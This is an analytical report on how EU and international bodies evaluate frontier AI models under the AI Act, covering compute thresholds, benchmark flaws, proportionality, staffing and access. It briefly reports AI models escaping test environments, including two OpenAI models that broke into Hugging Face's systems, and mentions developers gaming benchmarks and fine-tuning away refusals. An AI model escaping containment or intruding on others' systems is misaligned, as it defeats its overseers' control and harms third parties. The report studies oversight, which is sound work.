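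The law identifies these models first by their training compute. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ calculations. A machine that sustained 1,000 petaflops, slightly less than the Linpack speed of the supercomputer Frontier, would reach it in 10²⁵ / 10¹⁸ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Mills also mentions a threshold of 10,000 registered business users, but under the Act this is one of several criteria the Commission can use to designate a model, not an automatic trigger.

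Compute is a convenient proxy for capability because a developer knows how much it used before anyone has tested the model. But a developer with better training methods could build an equally capable model with less compute and stay below the threshold. The Commission can also designate models by other criteria, which partly makes up for this.

The AI Office has four main powers over providers. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and request access to it, either to check compliance when the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply, reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Article 92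 matters most for measuring capability, because a developer that refuses access now risks a fine.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate those providers, evaluate their models and impose fines |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment |
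| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Later amendments left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to the last two dates in the table, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*. But under the Act itself, developers' duties applied for a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone, as Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

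An incident in July 2026 exposed another gap in the Act. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New York Times found that the case fell into a grey area because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). This exemption makes the Act poorly suited to models that are dangerous while still inside the company. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post.

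### Deciding which models the law covers

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model relies on vague terms such as "significant generality". In 2024 the Commission said the AI Office would clarify the definition using research at the Joint Research Centre, according to a copy of the Commission's questions and answers on IEU Monitoring.

Much of that research appeared in October 2025, when the Joint Research Centre (2025) released six studies written by outside researchers and edited by the Centre's staff. The studies carry a disclaimer that they don't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Their subjects include compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and the classification of models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

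Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose to classify models by what they can do. Two of the four authors, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, had designed the AIcollaboratory with Emilia Gómez, who co-edited the new study. They propose measuring four groups of abilities:

- attention and scan
- comprehension and compositional expression
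- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

To measure these abilities, they suggest a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe). Evaluators rate how much of each ability a test question demands, then look for the level at which a model begins to fail. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions at level 3 correctly and 45% of those at level 4. If its ability is defined as the level at which it would succeed half the time, a straight line between the two results gives 3 + (70 − 50) / (70 − 45) = 3.8. Adding a hundred easy questions would raise the model's average score but not change this figure.

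Each question's difficulty comes from the ratings, so evaluators can assess a single model without the results the AIcollaboratory lacked from many systems. The outcome therefore depends on the quality of the ratings.

Burden and colleagues combine the results for the four groups into one score for generality. They illustrate the method with results from existing models and advise on where to set a threshold. The choice of formula could decide whether the law applies to a model. With a plain average, for example, a model at levels 5, 5, 1 and 1 would receive the same score as one at level 3 in all four groups, although only the second is equally able in each. The score also does not measure danger, since none of the four groups is specific to weapons or cyberattacks.

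When a company modifies somebody else's model, regulators also have to decide whether the result is a new model with its own duties. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. Evaluators can measure the change directly, by comparing the two models' abilities or their answers to individual questions, or they can use proxies such as the amount of compute and data used in the modification.

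Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that don't show up in the total score. If two versions of a model each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, they could differ on as many as 400, because the new version might get all 200 of the old one's failures right and fail 200 others. Proxies such as the amount of extra training are easier to collect, but a small amount of extra training can have a large effect on a model, for instance by removing its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

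Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose considering a model's reach alongside its capabilities, safety results and compute. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains that reach means the number of people who use the model. A model with ordinary abilities could do widespread damage if 100 million people relied on its bad medical advice. This proposal is the closest of the three to the Centre's earlier work on uptake, but it counts the users of one model, while the earlier work counted the firms that use any AI.

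### Nine problems with benchmarks

Providers of the most advanced models have to evaluate them, so the AI Office needs to judge how far it can trust the results. In Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues' *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, seven researchers at the Joint Research Centre examined what earlier work had found wrong with benchmarks. They reviewed about 110 studies and concentrated on tests that software runs without direct human involvement, according to the European Commission. They then sorted the criticisms into nine groups, shown here with simple illustrations:

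| Problem | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Poor data or documentation | Nobody knows who wrote the answer key or how many answers are wrong |
| A weak link between the test and the ability | Chemistry exam questions stand in for skill in a laboratory |
| Missing social and cultural context | A test of offensive language from one country serves as a test for all |
| A narrow range of tests | Evaluators give only text questions to a model that also handles images and sound |
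| Commercial influence | A company promotes the benchmark on which its own model does best |
| Gaming | A developer trains a model on questions that resemble the test |
| Habit among researchers | Researchers keep using a weak test because earlier papers used it |
| Rapid progress | All leading models score close to 100% |
| Growing complexity | A test covers known dangers and misses an ability nobody expected |

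*AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the review, also mentions data contamination, in which a model has already seen the test material, and failures to separate signal from noise. On a test of 100 questions, for example, a model that succeeds 80% of the time in the long run will score below 76 or above 84 by chance in about a quarter of attempts. A lead of two points over a rival is therefore very weak evidence of greater ability.

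Eriksson and colleagues collected studies that identify shortcomings, so their review shows the variety of problems, but a regulator couldn't use it to work out what share of benchmarks is unreliable. The findings are still a serious objection to the AIcollaboratory's bulk collection of published scores. A large database can average out some random errors, but if many developers have trained their models on test questions, adding more of their scores will not correct the bias.

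### How much testing is enough

More thorough tests cost more, and developers have objected to the Act's evaluation rules over cost and intellectual property, according to Mills. EU law requires regulators to keep the burdens they impose in proportion to their aims. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, applies this principle to model testing. Nine of its 22 authors worked at the AI Office and two at the Joint Research Centre, and they wrote in a personal capacity.

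The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) explains the three steps:

1. Suitability: does the evaluation provide enough information about a specific risk?
2. Necessity: is there a less intrusive or less demanding evaluation that provides comparable information?
3. Balancing: is the information worth the burden?

Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a model could help a beginner produce a dangerous virus. A general knowledge quiz would probably fail the first step. If two laboratory-planning tests were equally informative, but one required access to the model's internal parameters and the other only ordinary access, the office should choose the second. It would then still have to decide whether that test was worth the time and money.

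The same reasoning applies to the number of attempts. If a model has a 3% chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a test with one attempt will almost certainly not reveal the danger. The chance of at least one success is 78% with 50 attempts, 95% with 100 and 99.8% with 200. Evaluators therefore learn much more from 50 attempts than from one, but going from 100 to 200 doubles the amount of testing and raises the chance of seeing a success by less than five percentage points.

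Real evaluations rarely allow such calculations, because nobody knows the success rate in advance and there is no common unit for information about different risks. Mougan and colleagues want researchers to document how effective and burdensome their evaluations are and compare them with other evaluations. This would help, but developers know most about the burden and have a reason to overstate it. The balancing step also depends on how much harm a missed danger could cause, which is partly a political judgement.

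### Who runs the tests

The AI Office is responsible for evaluating models under the Act, but its own staff is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit in July 2026. According to Uuk, The New York Times put the office's AI safety unit at about 40 people by late September. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported in August that the office was also recruiting.

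Contractors do much of the technical preparation. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender split into six lots. Five of the lots each cover one risk: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and broader harm to society. The EU's Digital Europe Programme funds the tender, and bids were due in August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

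The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of ability would be worrying. They also develop evaluation tools, which the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: technical assistance for AI safety* describes as "private to the Commission". Keeping the tests private makes it harder for developers to train models on them, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests are good.

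The American research organisation FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it promises the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio, another member of the group, is developing the biological tests (SecureBio, 2026).

The Joint Research Centre has a supporting role. The European Commission describes the Centre's current work as research on benchmarking methods and on categories of general-purpose models. The AI Office also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose job includes advising on model testing.

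By early December 2026 the AI Office did not appear to have published an evaluation of any frontier model. Its public enforcement had consisted mainly of questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from their test environments, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. On 23 November the AI Act's scientific panel was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

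An open letter that month also suggests that formal evaluations had not begun. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups and several researchers and politicians urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted it to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results. The letter isn't conclusive, because the office or its contractors could have tested a model without announcing it.

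The clearest public case of an EU body testing frontier models comes from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 10 September 2026 a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had earlier received access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. It got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with the company, so the access seems to have come from negotiation rather than an order under Article 92. The new legal powers may still have strengthened the Commission's position in those talks.

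The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop for January 2027 on who should qualify, what they should see and what they could publish. Embedded evaluators could examine models that a company uses only internally, which outside testers might not know about. But they would depend on the company's co-operation every day, and the workshop may discuss safeguards such as rotating the evaluators.

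In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) writes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. She considers such access necessary but insufficient, because developers also decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them. The AI Office could then judge whether a company had stopped testing too early.

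### What else changed with the law

The legal mandate was only one of several changes that coincided with the Joint Research Centre's move from mapping AI uptake to helping a regulator, so comparing its work before and after does not isolate the law's effect. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the EU adopted it in 2024, when the public and politicians were far more worried about powerful models. By then models could also do much more, so there were more dangerous abilities to test for. A research centre might have taken up model evaluation even without a new law.

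Some evidence supports this. The AIcollaboratory shows that the Centre was interested in measuring AI's abilities years before the Act. The British and American institutes' voluntary arrangements with developers show that testing doesn't require a legal power to demand access. The Centre's researchers also advised the Commission while it developed the Act, so their expertise helped to shape the law as well as being shaped by it.

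Some of the Centre's recent work nevertheless follows directly from the law, such as its work on whether a modified model counts as a new one "under the EU AI Act". The Act's effect on actual testing is much harder to judge, because the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months by early December 2026.

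## Why these bodies did not test frontier models

A serious test of an unreleased model has six main requirements. Before 2023 the three monitoring bodies met few of them:

| What a serious test needs | OECD | Joint Research Centre | GPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the unreleased model, ideally with fewer safeguards | None known | None known | None known |
| Engineers who can build tasks and draw out a model's best performance | Analysts and outside advisers | Researchers who specialised in AI benchmarks | Outside experts, including leading AI researchers |
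| Compute for many attempts at each task | None known for this purpose | None known for this purpose | None known for this purpose |
| Secure handling of models and results | Restricted documents, but no known arrangements for models | No known arrangements for models | No known arrangements for models |
| Authority to demand information from developers | None | None under AI Watch | None |
| Speed, so that results arrive before release | 22 months from first work to publication of the compute blueprint | Occasional reports and an index | Annual work plan |

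"None known" means only that there is no public evidence. Little public information is available about the staffing and funding of AI work at the OECD and the Joint Research Centre.

A lack of resources only partly explains why these bodies did not test frontier models, because governments can supply resources. In June 2023 the British department responsible for AI employed one frontier AI researcher. By the following February its new AI Safety Institute was testing models that companies had not yet released. A full explanation must also cover why no government or group of governments gave similar resources to the bodies that already monitored AI for them.

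### The British comparison

The British team had money and political backing from the start. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced an initial £100 million and a structure copied from the country's Vaccine Taskforce, which could make many of its own decisions. Hogarth, a technology investor, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

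He measured recruitment by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years to more than 50 in the first 11 weeks (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). This measure is crude, since one veteran with 20 years of experience adds more to the total than six good engineers with three years each. But the growth was real, and it came despite low pay. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described persuading leading researchers to join the government as its hardest challenge, because it couldn't match the salaries at AI companies.

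Access came by agreement. Several large AI companies promised it in June 2023, although the taskforce was still working out the arrangements with them in late October. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November, nine companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported in February that testing before release had begun, almost eight months after the team started work. He had 23 technical researchers by then. The first published results followed in May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and came from models already open to the public. (The institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025.)

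The AI Security Institute says it now has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its tests provide information that none of the monitors' indicators contain. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025.

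Voluntary access has weaknesses. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a dispute over a late safety report for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Without that definition, a company that has promised tests "before deployment" could call a public release an experiment and postpone the tests.

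The British case is an imperfect comparison, because the taskforce began after ChatGPT had drawn politicians' attention to AI, and hosting a summit gave the government unusual influence over companies. It still gives a rough idea of the cost and time involved, and helps to distinguish obstacles that a determined government could remove from those specific to international bodies.

### Mandates and audiences

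The three bodies' founding documents favoured growth and the use of AI. The OECD and EU texts called for figures on AI activity and uptake. GPAI's terms of reference focused it on applying AI and putting agreed principles into practice.

Later work had the same priorities. In its compute blueprint, the OECD warned that governments' ignorance of their own computing capacity "may jeopardise domestic economic goals". GPAI (2026) shows that this emphasis has lasted. Ministers held their talks in the spirit of India's AI summit, whose aims they described as inclusive growth and people-centred innovation.

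However, there is good evidence that mandates do not fully explain the lack of testing. The European Commission's early promise to benchmark AI systems could easily have justified tests by its own research centre, but AI Watch collected results from elsewhere. The OECD built its AI Capability Indicators even though the Recommendation did not explicitly instruct it to rate models, and justified them partly by the Recommendation's concern with AI's influence on the job market. Its staff could therefore interpret the mandate broadly, but they did so to cover work and education.

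The audience probably influenced that choice. The OECD's education research centre produced the indicators, and its main examples concern workers, teachers and students. Contributors to the compute blueprint included officials from ministries of science, education, digital affairs and the economy, as well as from telecommunications regulators. The list includes no defence ministry or intelligence agency. By contrast, three of the seven initial members of the British taskforce's advisory board came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

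Having civilian officials as their audience made these bodies less likely to test models but did not rule it out. Officials who plan training courses need to know which jobs AI might change, and they have little use for a finding that a model can complete the fourth step of a cyberattack. But civilian officials can also support security testing. The British taskforce was part of a science and technology department, and a British digital official co-chaired the OECD's compute group.

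### Budgets

GPAI's budget was unstable, so it would have struggled to pay for a permanent testing team. The British institute's £66 million a year is more than ten times the minimum that Andrew Wyckoff suggested in his Brookings article for a new international body. His estimate was for an organisation that brings governments and experts together, so it would leave little money for engineers and computing.

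The evidence that a lack of money prevented testing is much weaker for the OECD and the Joint Research Centre. The OECD could afford a five-year project on AI capabilities with the help of 55 outside experts. Some useful tests are also inexpensive. Before the Bletchley summit, British researchers gave language models 101 questions on microbiology. According to the AI Safety Institute (2024), accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A few people could repeat such a test on every new public model.

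Thorough testing has since become more demanding. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that low-budget evaluations can understate models' capabilities. Although a small budget is therefore a good reason not to build a British-style institute, it hardly justifies running no tests at all.

### Approval by many governments

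An OECD paper on a subject like compute usually goes through a committee of member governments. The blueprint was approved 20 months after the expert group started work, and a developer might train, test and release a model in less time. Governments might also disagree about publishing results that embarrassed a company from one of their countries.

The need for consensus among governments can explain at most the OECD's slowness. The Joint Research Centre and, before the merger, GPAI's experts didn't need many governments' approval, and they didn't test frontier models either. The need for consensus could be a larger obstacle for GPAI now.

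### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

The idea that governments should measure AI systems themselves existed well before the British taskforce. Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that officials were repeatedly caught unprepared because they lacked timely information about the technology.

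They mainly wanted governments to examine AI systems already in use for bias, reliability and potentially dangerous abilities, and to follow the development of new abilities through research papers, benchmark scores and the amount of computing behind them. They suggested security as one field to monitor, including systems that could attack or defend other software on their own. They thought a surge of progress in attack might prompt a government to spend more on defence.

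Whittlestone and Clark cited a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as an example of what a public body could do. NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems from different companies and found large differences in how well they worked for different groups of people. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such tests to be continuous because companies keep updating their products. In their view, governments could hire outside researchers for some of the work, but officials should set the aims and keep control of the data. This would also build up a group of public employees who understood the technology.

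They suggested starting with small pilots, such as competitions to find weaknesses in computer vision systems. They also warned that the plan could fail if a government set up a measurement body that produced information no policymaker needed. Each early project should therefore answer a question that a particular part of government had asked.

Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments did not use AI metrics systematically and that their usual method, convening experts, was "too ad-hoc and slow". They accepted that expert meetings could be the best option when little was known, but thought continuous monitoring would show when to call one.

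Whittlestone and Clark cited the OECD's policy database and Stanford University's AI Index as examples of attempts to compare countries. They objected that such projects tended to be run by institutions without government-level access to national data, and sometimes by institutions that might not last. This criticism fits the OECD poorly, since it is a permanent organisation and governments submit their own policies to its database. Whittlestone and Clark did not criticise the OECD for failing to test models.

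Their proposal was also much more limited than what the British institute later did. In a footnote, they said that governments would examine what was commercially available and would not seek more access than an ordinary customer had. A government following this plan might have found a dangerous ability soon after a model's release, but usually too late to influence the decision to release it.

The idea of measuring capabilities therefore already existed, and people close to the institutions involved knew of it. Clark became a co-chair of the OECD's compute group. Matt Clifford, whom Whittlestone and Clark thanked for discussions or comments on drafts, became vice-chair of the British taskforce's advisory board. These connections don't prove that the paper led to the taskforce, but they make it unlikely that ignorance of the idea explains the lack of testing. There is less evidence that anyone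 urged these bodies to test unreleased models before 2023.

### The late arrival of general-purpose models

When the three bodies took shape, most AI products did one kind of task. The policy problems that Whittlestone and Clark listed in 2021 were facial recognition, deepfakes, biased systems and recommendation algorithms that might radicalise people. A government could study these through specialised tests like NIST's, or through complaints and surveys. It had less reason to employ a permanent team to examine one model for dozens of abilities.

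National governments' behaviour supports this explanation. If mandates or consensus had been the only obstacles, national governments, which faced neither, should have started testing much earlier. Yet the United Kingdom, which had ministries, intelligence agencies and the power to pass laws, had almost nobody in its responsible department to test frontier models until 2023.

Even in mid-2023, specialists often had priorities other than testing frontier models. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a review of existing monitors by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, described AI Watch's coverage as broad but limited mainly to Europe, and noted that the OECD focused on strategies, skills and investment. Its first suggestions for the British government were a public record of AI failures, better data on compute and advance notice of large training runs. Further on, it listed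 regulators' power to test systems as one of several ways to gather information.

This explanation is much weaker for the period after 2023. The OECD and GPAI knew about powerful general-purpose models by then, and GPAI's SAFE project reviewed the tests that British and American institutes had run. Yet the OECD does not plan to start developing its own tests until 2027, and those concern human abilities in general. Public alarm came too late to influence AI Watch, which ended in 2022, but the other two bodies had time to respond.

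### Access to the models

No developer had to give any of the three bodies an unreleased model, so they could not have tested one before release even if they had had the engineers and computers. National governments are in a stronger position, as the Ada Lovelace Institute observed, because companies may trust them with commercially sensitive information and parliaments can give them the power to demand it. The AI Act gave the EU such a power over general-purpose models.

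Organisations can sometimes get access to models without the legal power to demand it. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the non-profit METR, then called ARC Evals, had examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release. The British institute also obtained its access through agreements. There is no public record of the OECD, GPAI or AI Watch asking a developer for an unreleased model and being refused. If they never asked, their own priorities help explain why they lacked the access needed for testing.

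Lack of access also can't explain why they did so little testing of public models. Anyone with an account could question ChatGPT, and the OECD had tried GPT on PISA questions. Regular tests of this kind would have needed no special agreement. They would have missed abilities that safeguards hid, but produced more evidence than the OECD had when its experts rated AI in late 2024.

### Keeping security matters national

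Some capability test results are too sensitive to publish. If evaluators find a reliable way to get a public model to explain how to make a nerve agent, a full report would help people who want to make one. The British institute keeps details of its methods confidential and withholds results that affect national security. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute employs people from intelligence agencies and works with national security agencies on emerging threats.

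GPAI provides the clearest evidence that governments kept such work out of an international body. Its terms ruled out work on national defence, and its data governance experts wrote in a framework paper that the exclusion covered "defence and state security". Whittlestone and Clark expected some security monitoring to rely on classified information that only governments held.

However, GPAI's defence exclusion did not cover every security risk. A criminal who uses a commercial model to break into a hospital's computers is a problem for the police and the health service as well as the armed forces. The SAFE project could discuss tests of cyber and biological abilities while the exclusion applied. EU governments later went further when they approved the AI Act.

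The British institute has also shared its work with selected partners. It agreed to work with its American counterpart on testing and announced a partnership with the Canadian one. This suggests that governments may be willing to share sensitive work with a few close allies but hesitate to share it with dozens of countries. That would be a reason to keep such work out of the OECD, though no member government has publicly said that it blocked a proposal for this reason.

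### Industry's influence

Companies with an interest in what the monitoring covered took part in much of it. The compute blueprint is the most obvious case. Its co-chairs included an NVIDIA employee, and companies that sell computing equipment, such as Lenovo and Atos, contributed alongside the large cloud providers. A chip maker benefits if governments decide they need more computing. AI developers might prefer officials to count data centres rather than look for dangerous abilities in their models.

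Participation alone doesn't show that companies had influence, though. Officials and academics also contributed to the blueprint, and a committee of governments approved it. Clark worked for a developer but had publicly asked governments to measure capabilities. The Joint Research Centre's own staff did much of AI Watch's work, and they did not test frontier models either. If companies were the main reason for the missing tests, we would expect AI Watch to differ more clearly from the OECD's expert groups.

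Better evidence would come from drafts and minutes. If an early OECD work plan had included tests of commercial models, and the next draft had dropped them after company representatives objected, that would be strong evidence of company influence, especially if officials had recorded no other reason. Weaker evidence would be a finding that, across many expert groups, those with more company members proposed fewer tests. Researchers would need to account for each group's subject, because a group on data centres naturally attracts chip makers.

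Industry can also influence these bodies indirectly, if experts avoid proposing something they expect companies to reject. Minutes would not record this. Interviews with former members could help to detect it, but people often remember their own motives too favorably. No public evidence from minutes or interviews has settled whether industry influenced these bodies.

### In defence of the monitors

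The three bodies can reasonably answer that they had a different job. Comparable national statistics are a public good. Once somebody has produced them, every government can use them, so no single government has much reason to pay for them. They also require agreed definitions. The gap between the Ipsos and Eurostat adoption rates shows that national figures would mean little if each country wrote its own survey. A labour ministry can't use the British institute's cyber tests to find out how many firms use AI or which workers need training.

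Whittlestone and Clark wanted this kind of information too, and their plan included comparing countries' research strengths and tracking industry's use of AI. They and the Ada Lovelace Institute both compared AI monitoring to inflation statistics, which governments find valuable even though they don't measure the quality of any particular product.

A large international body may also be a poor place to keep dangerous information. Suppose each of GPAI's 46 member governments had a 1% chance of leaking a sensitive result in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁶, or about 37%. With three governments, it would be about 3%. A body could limit the risk by giving full results to only a few members, but the others might then refuse to accept conclusions they couldn't check.

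Specialists are also scarce. If the OECD, GPAI and the Joint Research Centre had each built a testing team, they would have competed with national institutes for the same people, and developers might have had to negotiate with all of these bodies. Wyckoff defends a network of overlapping organisations, which he calls a "regime complex", and counts both the OECD and the AI safety institutes as parts of it. He argues that such a network can adapt faster than one central institution and is harder for any one interest to capture.

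This defence is fairly strong for the period since 2023. It is much weaker for earlier years, because a division of labour requires another body to do the testing, and the British taskforce didn't exist when AI Watch ended. Countries without their own institute also depend on what others choose to tell them, and the British institute says it cannot test every released model.

The defence also does not cover work that is neither secret nor expensive. The British institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use in May 2024. An international body could use tools like this to run the same harmless tasks in many languages on public models, and publish the results with full details of its methods. It could also help governments agree on how to report a test, without holding an unreleased model.

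### Ranking the explanations

The evidence supports different explanations for different periods, so this ranking separates them. It puts the best-supported explanation overall first.

| Explanation | Support before 2023 | Support since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mandates and audiences centred on growth, uptake and jobs | Strong | Strong |
| 2. Late public concern about general-purpose models | Strong | Weak |
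| 3. No access to unreleased models | Moderate | Moderate for the OECD and GPAI |
| 4. Governments' wish to keep security matters national | Weak, except for GPAI | Moderate |
| 5. Small or unstable budgets | Strong for GPAI, unclear for the others | Unclear |
| 6. Approval by many governments | Weak | Moderate |
| 7. Industry influence | Possible, no direct evidence | Possible, no direct evidence |
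| 8. Nobody had thought of measuring capabilities | Contradicted by the record | Contradicted by the record |

It is debatable whether mandates and audiences should rank above late concern. Late concern better explains the years before 2023, since it also accounts for the inaction of national governments. It may even explain the mandates, which officials wrote before general-purpose models became a political issue. Mandates and audiences come first because they also help explain why the OECD, after hearing the warnings about frontier models, put its capability work into measuring how exposed jobs are to AI.

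Access ranks third because it was essential for testing unreleased models but could be negotiated. The rankings of security and budgets could easily change if governments released more of their records. For example, records showing a rejected request for testing money at the OECD would move budgets up the list, and a member government's written objection to handling sensitive results there would move security up.
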